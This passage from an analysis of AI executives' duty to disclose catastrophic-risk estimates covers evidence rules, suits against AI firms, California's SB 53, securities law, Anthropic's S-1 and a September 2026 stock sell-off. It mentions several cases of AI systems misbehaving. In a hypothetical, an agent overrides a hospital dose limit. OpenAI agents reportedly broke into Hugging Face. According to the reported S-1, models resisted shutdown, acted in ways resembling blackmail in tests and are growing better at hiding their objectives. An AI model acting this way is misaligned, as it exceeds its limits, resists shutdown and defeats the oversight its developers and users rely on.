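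A court can admit an executive's estimate as evidence even if she called it a guess. In a 1978 case, an employee of a research center was keeping its wolf at his home. He hadn't seen how a boy was injured there, but he left his boss a note saying that the wolf had bitten him. The appeals court ruled that the note was admissible against the center because an employee's statement doesn't have to rest on personal knowledge, as LexPlug's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc* explains. State courts, which are hearing many of the suits against AI companies, have their own rules. California's rule is narrower for ordinary employees, but it covers people authorized to speak for the company, which normally includes the chief executive.

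Evidence that passes the hearsay rule must still be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Under Rule 403, a federal judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### What an estimate could help to prove

| Issue | What the plaintiff must show | How the estimate might help | The company's likely reply |
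|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knew its product was dangerous | The chief executive said AI was dangerous | She meant future systems |
| Foreseeability | A reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm | She predicted that AI would act against people's wishes | Extinction is a different kind of harm |
| Conscious disregard | The company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway | She saw a 15 percent risk and kept building | She was also paying for research to reduce it |

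Conscious disregard can be the most expensive of these because it can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company must tie the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent, so a chief executive's beliefs matter more than a junior engineer's.

But most injuries that reach court have little to do with human extinction. An executive who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone by 2050 hasn't said that today's chatbot will encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. Extinction would also leave nobody to sue. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, has spoken of the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits", but an article in Hindustan Times notes that some lawyers would have to survive to bring it. An extinction estimate is more relevant to a suit over an AI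 agent that escaped its developer's control and attacked a power grid, and most relevant to a suit that asks a court to stop development before a catastrophe happens.

### From podcast to jury

Suppose the head of an AI company tells a podcast host in March 2027 that she puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 15 percent, and that "our models sometimes ignore instructions." A year later, a hospital is using the company's agent to manage drug orders. The agent overrides a dose limit, a patient dies, and his widow sues the company in federal court for negligence and punitive damages.

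Her lawyers quote the podcast on the first page of the complaint. This causes bad publicity but has little legal effect at first, because the judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. The negligence claim depends on what the agent did and what precautions the company took, so it would probably survive without the podcast.

The case then moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The widow's lawyers obtain a message in which an engineer warned, six weeks before the death, that the agent sometimes overrode dose limits.

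Before the trial, the company asks the judge to exclude the podcast. Its hearsay argument fails, but its relevance argument is stronger. The 15 percent figure has almost no bearing on dose limits, and jurors who heard it might punish the company for endangering humanity rather than for one patient's death. The judge excludes the figure but admits the sentence about ignoring instructions, because that is close to what the agent did. Another judge might have admitted both or neither, since Rule 403 gives judges a lot of discretion.

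The executive could still make things worse for herself by testifying that she never imagined a model might disobey, because the widow's lawyer could then play the recording to contradict her. But the engineer's message is the most damaging evidence, and the jury would have seen it even if she had never gone on the podcast.

The reasons behind an estimate let the public judge it, but they are also what helps plaintiffs most. A cautious lawyer might therefore let an executive give her estimate but tell her not to explain it. She can partly avoid this problem by using examples that her company has already published.

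### How plaintiffs have used executives' warnings

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and his account of stockpiling guns, gold and gas masks. It offers these as evidence that he and OpenAI knew about the dangers of ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until 2022. Knowledge matters to the penalty because the state is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. But the complaint also criticizes Altman for reassuring people. In 2025 he said that OpenAI was learning to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low", and Florida disputes that the stakes are low.

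In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Autoritetet e Floridës i kërkojnë gjykatës të bllokojë ChatGPT-në e OpenAI-t* says the state relied especially on Altman's recent warnings. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations Security Council that humanity could lose control of AI's future. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026) says the motion highlights a claim by OpenAI that ChatGPT "poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind". If that description is accurate, Florida misapplied warnings about much more powerful AI to a product people already use, a kind of distortion that executives have good reason to worry about.

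On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block them from developing more advanced models. The executives' warnings are central to the suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's 25 percent figure and says "Defendants are not wrong" about the danger. Meta and Google were sued even though they had declined to give a percentage. The complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had said only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", and cites a research paper from Google DeepMind.

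Other suits depend much less on what executives have said about catastrophic risk:

- Eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety.
- Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, wants punitive damages and has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI. Her case rests on design decisions and the rushed launch of one model, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

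Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk still told jurors about his "extreme concerns". While the jury was out of the room, the judge pointed out that he was building a company in the same field "despite these risks", so his warnings also raised doubts about his own conduct. He lost because he had sued too late, as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports, so the outcome doesn't show how much such warnings matter in court.

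A complaint contains allegations, and a lawyer can quote almost anything in one. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a jury may hear an AI executive's estimate of extinction risk, or whether such an estimate helps prove knowledge or conscious disregard. Florida's September motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI was also asking a federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

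### California's rule on misleading statements

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

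SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than mass death or extinction. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* puts it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The clause also covers only the developer's own frontier models, so it may not apply to a remark about what the whole industry might build by 2050.

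A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the clause encourages companies to avoid the subject, because saying nothing is probably safest. To test this, suppose an executive has a private estimate of the chance that her company's models will cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it:

| Private estimate | Public statement | Likely result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
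| 15% | "About 15 percent, though that's a personal judgment" | Protected, if she has reasonable grounds for it |
| 15% | Declines to answer | No statement to punish |
| 15% | "Our models pose no serious risk" | Probably a violation |
| 15% | "Our models passed every safety test", which is true | Possibly misleading |
| 1% | "50 percent", to make the models sound powerful | Probably a violation |

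The commenter is right that silence is slightly safer than candor, since a prosecutor could always dispute whether an estimate was reasonable. But under the clause, false reassurance is far riskier than honest alarm. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

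Large developers can't avoid the subject altogether, because SB 53 also requires them to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can report their company to the authorities if it misrepresents its framework. No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet.

### What silence keeps out of court

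Even if executives stay silent in public, their private records can be used in lawsuits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read entries from his personal diary to the jury in Musk's case. Florida's complaint then quoted one in which he had asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) told the company to preserve all materials about concerns or complaints over safeguards for testing its models, and warned of sanctions if it didn't. Alabama also subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

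If Coxon is right that executives express fear privately, their colleagues can testify to it and some of their messages probably survive. Staying silent in public doesn't remove that evidence, and jurors may judge an executive more harshly for hiding a danger than for warning everyone about it.

To avoid creating evidence, an executive would have to stop discussing the danger at work as well as in public, including with the engineers who could reduce it. That would make an accident, and therefore a lawsuit, more likely. A lawyer could still ask her under oath what she had believed.

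Silence has some legal value for an executive. Plaintiffs can quote her public remarks in their first filing, before they have obtained any internal documents, and her conversations with her own lawyers are usually privileged. But stating a probability of catastrophe may add little to what her company has already published. In its S-1, for instance, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

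### Whether candor leads to more lawsuits

No study has measured how an AI executive's candor affects lawsuits against her company. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began adopting a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that the average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs fell by about 59 percent. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, so the policy may not explain the whole decline.

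In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Legislators had hoped these laws would reduce lawsuits. The study used eight years of claims data on 90 percent of the physicians in one specialty. Among doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of being sued and the average payment, but they made no substantial difference for surgeons. One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

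These findings are compatible, because Michigan combined disclosure with investigations and offers of money, while apology laws only encourage doctors to say sorry. An executive's estimate is more like an apology in that it comes without compensation, but it doesn't reveal to listeners that they have been injured. Kristie Carrier, for example, would have known that her daughter had died whatever Altman said about extinction. The Michigan study weakens the claim that candor must raise legal costs, but the research on apologies is a reason not to promise executives that those costs will be low.

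### Whether the company's losses can outweigh the duty

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces 20 suits, each for $50 million, and an executive's candid remark raises its chance of losing each one by 2 percentage points. The expected cost of the remark is 20 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $20 million, which is 0.002 percent of the company's value. The remark might cost the company far more in a single enormous case, but the underlying injury would still account for most of its liability.

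Some of the legal cost of speaking candidly shouldn't count as a reason for silence. Damages compensate people whom a company has wrongfully injured. If an executive's estimate of the risk helps to prove that her company ignored a danger, hiding the estimate lets the company keep money it owes to its victims. The risk of an unjust verdict does count, for example if an irrelevant remark shocks the jurors. Judges can reduce this risk by excluding the remark or telling the jury how to use it. The executive can also reduce it by saying which outcome, period and systems she has in mind.

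A court order to stop development could cost a company much more than damages would. But in a suit like the nonprofits', the judge would be deciding whether the work is too dangerous to continue, and the executive's estimate of the risk bears directly on that. If she withholds it because she fears the decision, she is doing what McLellan did when she withheld a risk from Montgomery because she feared what Montgomery would choose.

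The executive also has obligations to employees and investors, who would lose money if the company did. But investors chose to accept the risk of lawsuits in return for a share of the profits, while most of the people AI might kill did not choose to be put at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. A stronger argument for silence is that lawsuits could bankrupt a careful company and leave the field to reckless rivals, which would also harm the people at risk. An executive who makes this argument would need evidence that her candor, rather than her products, might ruin the company.

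The excuse also does badly on Bok's publicity test, because few people would accept a policy of "we won't tell you how dangerous we think our work is, because you might use it to sue us". Fear of lawsuits can justify careful wording, legal advice before an interview and a refusal to discuss a particular accident while a case is pending, but not withholding a general estimate of the risk for years.

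Eight states are suing OpenAI mainly over its claims of safety, so an executive who feared lawsuits would be as careful about reassuring the public as about discussing extinction. If she won't discuss extinction on her lawyers' advice but keeps telling customers that her products are safe, fear of lawsuits is probably not her real reason.

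## What securities law forbids, permits and requires executives to say

People who buy a company's shares can also sue it, under different rules from those that protect an injured customer. A chief executive might cite these rules as another excuse for silence, saying she can't discuss the odds of catastrophe because a company has to keep quiet while it is selling shares. If the law did forbid her to discuss them, she would have a valid excuse for as long as the ban lasted.

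Suppose an AI executive tells a television interviewer, "I think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe", and explains that she means human extinction from AI by 2050. No American securities rule bans that statement in all circumstances. One set of rules can make it wise to wait a few weeks before saying it, and another requires a company selling shares to describe the danger.

### The quiet period

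"Quiet period" is an informal name for the time around a share sale when the Securities Act of 1933 restricts publicity. Under Section 5 of the Act, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, usually an S-1. The SEC's view is that publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it doesn't mention them. The SEC wants buyers to rely on the prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, rather than on hype.

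Sending the SEC a confidential draft doesn't count as filing, so the strictest limits last until the company files publicly. In the meantime, Rule 135 lets the company announce the planned sale with a few basic facts. Anthropic did this on June 1, 2026, in a short notice that didn't give a price or number of shares. Once the S-1 is public, executives may pitch the shares to investors in person, but most written offers must still meet prospectus requirements. Some limits continue for 25 days after the sale.

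The SEC has made exceptions. Rule 163A generally protects what a company says more than 30 days before it files publicly, provided the company doesn't mention the sale and takes reasonable steps to keep the statement from circulating again in the 30 days before filing. Rule 169 lets a company keep giving customers the factual information they usually get, but a forecast of human extinction wouldn't qualify.

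A company that breaks the rules may have to delay its share sale or buy back shares from buyers who want a refund. In August 2004, just before Google first sold shares to the public, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court found a violation. The sale went ahead that month.

The executive's sentence would probably not help sell shares, although a critic could argue that it advertises how powerful her product is. A cautious lawyer might tell her to give no interviews in the month before filing. That advice would justify a delay, and she should be able to say roughly when the delay will end.

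Anthropic's leaders spoke publicly about catastrophic risk while the SEC was reviewing the draft. Hubinger published his estimate, and Amodei discussed the danger on CNN and wrote an essay urging the industry to slow down. The essay appeared on September 12, 44 days before the public filing, so it fell outside the 30-day window. Anthropic may have expected to file sooner, since The State of AI wrote after Hubinger's post that the company would have to set out its risks in roughly three weeks. Legal advice could help explain why Amodei gave Cooper no figure, but he offered a different reason and had already disliked the question a year earlier.

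### Regulation FD

Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", bars listed companies from tipping off favored investors. If a senior official gives important unpublished information to people such as fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also tell the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it wasn't. The rule covers Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, which listed in November, but not OpenAI, which is still private.

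The executive could break this rule by giving her estimate only at a private dinner for fund managers, whereas on national television she tells everyone at once. If she posts it online, investors should know where to look. In 2012, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated but took no action, and it advised companies to tell investors in advance which social media accounts they use for news.

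If Coxon is right that executives express more fear in private, Regulation FD gives those at listed companies a reason to say the same things in public, at least when investors hear the private remarks.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also forbids half-truths, which mislead people by leaving out a material fact. It applies to shares in private companies, such as OpenAI, as well as public ones. Investors who sue must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless.

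In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that silence isn't misleading unless the speaker has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally amounts to silence. Basic, a manufacturer, was sued because it had denied merger talks that were taking place. An AI executive who declines to comment on extinction risk therefore faces much less legal risk than one who falsely says she isn't worried.

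The Court went further in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored liquids, including high-sulfur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulfur in ship fuel that threatened demand for this oil, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its reports. After the company announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41 percent, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

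The justices ruled unanimously that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. They compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

So investors generally can't use this part of Rule 10b-5 against an executive who never mentions catastrophe. They may have a case if she says "our safeguards have this under control" while privately believing there is a 10 percent chance of extinction. If she gives the 10 percent figure and believes it, she has not made a false statement.

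### Opinions and forecasts

An estimate of extinction risk is an opinion, and the Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* (2015) when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it is wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how she formed it. For example, investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful may assume that it has consulted a lawyer.

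The executive's sentence is therefore honest if she believes the risk is 10 percent, even if no catastrophe has occurred by 2050. It could be misleading if she implied that her safety team agreed when the team had told her the risk was 40 percent. She can avoid this by saying that the figure is her own rough judgment and that some colleagues are more worried. *Omnicare* was about registration statements, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

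Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. Investors usually can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This safe harbor doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC can't use it either.

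A lawyer could cite that gap in the safe harbor as a reason to say nothing before an IPO. But an executive doesn't break the law just by lacking a special defense, and under *Omnicare* a sincere, properly explained opinion doesn't need one. The safe harbor might not cover her statement even after an IPO, because it mainly covers forecasts of a company's own plans and results. The gap matters more to an executive who promises that AI will double her company's revenue, since investors are more likely to sue when good news proves wrong.

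### The duty to list risks

A company can break the law by leaving a material risk out of its S-1. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. If the S-1 omits a material fact that the rules required, buyers can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. *Macquarie* didn't change this liability.

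A company whose leaders think AI might kill everyone would therefore be unwise to leave the subject out of its S-1. The company probably has to describe the danger of catastrophe, but Item 105 doesn't ask for a probability or anyone's personal estimate, so an executive who puts the risk at 10 percent doesn't have to include that figure.

| Rule | Private company planning an IPO, such as OpenAI | Listed company, such as Nvidia |
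|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | Applies | Mostly applies around new share sales, with looser limits |
| Regulation FD | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Rule 10b-5 | Applies when people trade its shares | Applies |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | Not available | Available for most forecasts |
| Duty to list risks | Applies to its S-1 | Applies to its annual reports, with quarterly updates |

### Anthropic's S-1

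Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Mint, 93 of its 335 pages are about risks, while SpaceX, which listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so the length alone proves little.

The content is more unusual. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes the key sentence, in which Anthropic reports concerns, raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards.

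The passages that the Associated Press, CBS News and *Fortune* quote contain no probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, instead reports an estimate of 10 to 25 percent from Amodei's public remarks. She describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, although his 25 percent also covered less extreme outcomes.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot". The passive voice matters because a reader can't tell from "concerns have been raised" whether Amodei shares them.

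The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* reported that a draft that leaked in September already contained the warning about existential risk. When asked about the warning on CNBC on September 29, SEC chair Paul Atkins called it "an unusual type of disclosure" and said he hadn't seen one like it before, according to Asianet Newsable. He also said that SEC staff ask companies questions to get the disclosure investors need.

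The review left the warning in but may have toned down the company's boasts. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared the seven drafts and noticed that a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" had disappeared. The lawyer credits the SEC's staff with this and similar edits, but had to infer their role because the SEC hadn't yet published its letters to Anthropic.

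John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, thought in mid-September that Anthropic might already have disclosed enough in its confidential draft. In an article carried by Hindustan Times, he said that once the SEC signs off on a company's disclosures, they limit its liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. He noted that product liability is a separate matter. The SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus when it signs off, and the Securities Act forbids companies to claim that it does. The protection comes mainly from the warning, because investors who were told about a danger can hardly claim that the company hid it.

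If Coffee is right, fear of shareholder suits is a reason for a company to disclose catastrophic risk. Vague wording gives less protection, especially if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning only that people could misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that some already had. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

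Direct Message News says Anthropic's S-1 describes its models as having already resisted shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail during tests, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the passage is about future systems. Even if IBTimes UK is right, investors would struggle to show that Anthropic had deceived them, because it had already published the results of its blackmail tests.

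### The sale and OpenAI's decision to wait

The sale went ahead despite the warning. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in late October that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become intertwined with public markets, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*. Anthropic filed an amended S-1 on November 2 and later set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it then sold about 980 million shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock awards and similar claims. The $81.3 billion it raised was a record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on November 19 and closed that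 day 17 percent above the offer price.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei still mentioned the possibility of losing control of increasingly powerful systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and he told Shontell that it wouldn't happen until 2027. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The Hindustan Times article treats this partly as a dig at Anthropic, because OpenAI had previously indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027.

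Altman's decision to delay may be prudent, but it keeps OpenAI's draft confidential, so the public can't yet read what the company would have to tell investors about catastrophic risk. The delay also makes the quiet period a poor excuse for OpenAI's executives not to state their own estimates of that risk. A public filing is probably months away, so Rule 163A lets them state those estimates now if they don't mention the share sale.

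### What investors learned

Anyone can read a public S-1, so Anthropic didn't give its investors secret information. But some of what it told them hadn't received much public attention:

- Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and misaligned models could undermine that work.
- Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their objectives.
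- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.
- Its business will lose to rivals unless AI increasingly builds better AI, in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

Amodei had named AI's growing ability to build its successors as a main reason to slow down, but investors who read the S-1 would learn that Anthropic's plans depend on the same process.

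Before the delay made headlines, the S-1 also mentioned that Anthropic had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in an essay on November 30, after the listing, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog's author, a critic of the company, doubts that outsiders can check the delay but believes that something was postponed, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. For the same reason, an estimate of catastrophic risk would be more credible in an S-1 than in an interview.

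Hubinger and Amodei, however, had already given public figures for the likelihood of catastrophe, which is more than the quoted passages of the S-1 provide. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that in the roadshow video for investors, Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles" and that Anthropic must manage the risks carefully. Neither remark indicates how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

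Securities law also protects investors' money, so someone who owns no shares has no claim under it, however likely AI is to kill her. Even many future shareholders won't have chosen the risk. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, points out in Common Dreams' *Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'* that people with broad index funds will probably own part of Anthropic within weeks without deciding to buy it. They also can't outvote its seven co-founders, who control 50.1 percent of the vote.

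### Whether boilerplate is enough

Suppose two AI companies put the same sentence in their S-1s: "Some researchers believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction." One chief executive privately thinks the chance of this happening by 2050 is 1 percent, and the other thinks it is 40 percent. The sentence is true in both filings, but investors can't tell from it that the two executives disagree.

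If an email revealed the 40 percent estimate and the second company's shares fell, investors could sue, arguing that the sentence was a half-truth because it attributed to "some researchers" a fear the chief executive shared. The company would reply that it had disclosed the risk and that no rule required it to disclose her estimate. No court appears to have decided such a case. The company's position looks stronger, but it would be weaker if the S-1 had also said that management considered the danger remote.

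So standard wording can probably satisfy the law while leaving an executive's belief unstated, but it doesn't fulfill her moral duty to disclose.

She could add her estimate to the S-1. Her lawyers might reasonably object that the estimate could become misleading if she changed her mind, and that some courts recognize a duty to correct statements that have gone out of date. She can address this by writing "as of October 2026, our chief executive puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at about 10 percent" and revising the figure in the company's annual reports.

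## Market-moving effects as a reason for silence

An honest estimate of extinction risk can cost investors money even when it is legal to publish. If the head of an AI company wrote in a prospectus that she saw a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2050, shareholders might rush to sell, and the losses would reach people whose pension funds own AI stocks. So far, commentators have suggested this motive for silence, but executives have not. Three of the industry's best-known leaders spoke about the dangers of AI on the same weekend in September 2026, and stock prices over the following days give some idea of how much harm candor might do.

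### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development on Saturday, September 12. Musk and Altman agreed with him, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public that year. AI stocks fell around the world on Monday.

Some of the largest losses reported from that day were temporary lows. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese company that has invested heavily in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 percent, while AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* reports that it closed down 10.7 percent. Nvidia fell as much as 4.3 percent, according to Mint, and closed down 3.4 percent. Chip stocks as a group hardly recovered. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index,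 which tracks the chip industry, closed down 5.9 percent.

| Stock or index | Loss during the day | Loss at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 13.2% | 10.7% | The Straits Times; AP |
| Philadelphia chip index | 6% | 5.9% | The Straits Times; RTTNews |
| Nvidia | 4.3% | 3.4% | Mint; AP |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.3% | 0.6% | AP |
| S&P 500 | 0.6% | 0.5% | Mint; AP |

Other technology stocks rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported morning gains of almost 2 percent for Alphabet, 1.6 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Meta. The Straits Times reported that Meta was down more than 1.4 percent in early trading, so the two reports probably used prices from different times. By the close, the communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, had gained 2.79 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*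 (2026). Software stocks gained 3.3 percent.

Investors had other worries that day, but interest rates alone don't explain well why chip stocks fell 5.9 percent while software stocks rose. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline after an attack, and oil prices jumped. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in almost three years, and traders saw a nearly 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centers. But investors already knew about the Fed meeting, and by the close the ten-year yield was within about 0.02 percentage points of Friday's level.

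The broad market soon recovered. The Nasdaq closed at a record on September 21, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. That was about 3 percent above its level on the Friday before the sell-off. On October 14 it was still 1.4 percent above that Friday's level, even after a fall that The Straits Times' *Nasdaq ends sharply lower as hot inflation data stirs rate-hike worries* (2026) attributes to inflation. The S&P 500 was up 1.4 percent after a week and 0.8 percent after a month. These indexes cover many companies, so people who owned only SoftBank or Nvidia may have done worse.

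### What an event study can show

Financial researchers use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They start with the stock's actual return on the day and subtract the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

Abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Beta (*β*) measures how much the stock usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. Alpha (*α*) is the stock's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from several months of prices before the event.

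Suppose Nvidia's beta is 2. The S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent on September 14, so Nvidia should have fallen about 0.96 percent. It fell 3.4 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of −3.4 + 0.96, or about −2.4 percent. With a beta of 1.5, the abnormal return is −2.7 percent. The choice of beta matters little here because the market barely moved.

Researchers then ask whether a gap that large is unusual. If Nvidia's daily return typically differs from the predicted one by about 2 percentage points, a gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. The chip index is better evidence because news about individual companies mostly averages out. Assuming the same beta of 2, the index's abnormal return was about −4.9 percent.

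An event study has two weaknesses in this case. Nvidia is such a large part of the S&P 500 that subtracting the market's fall also subtracts some of the effect a researcher wants to measure. It also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news from the same weekend. SoftBank's shareholders may have cared less about Amodei's essay than about Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale, which postponed a large payday for early investors.

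### Whether investors feared extinction or a slowdown

Adobe rose 5.3 percent and Intuit, which makes tax software, rose 5.5 percent. If investors had only become convinced that human extinction was 5 percentage points more likely within the next few years, most shares should have lost roughly 5 percent of their value, regardless of what the company sold, because shareholders would receive no dividends after extinction.

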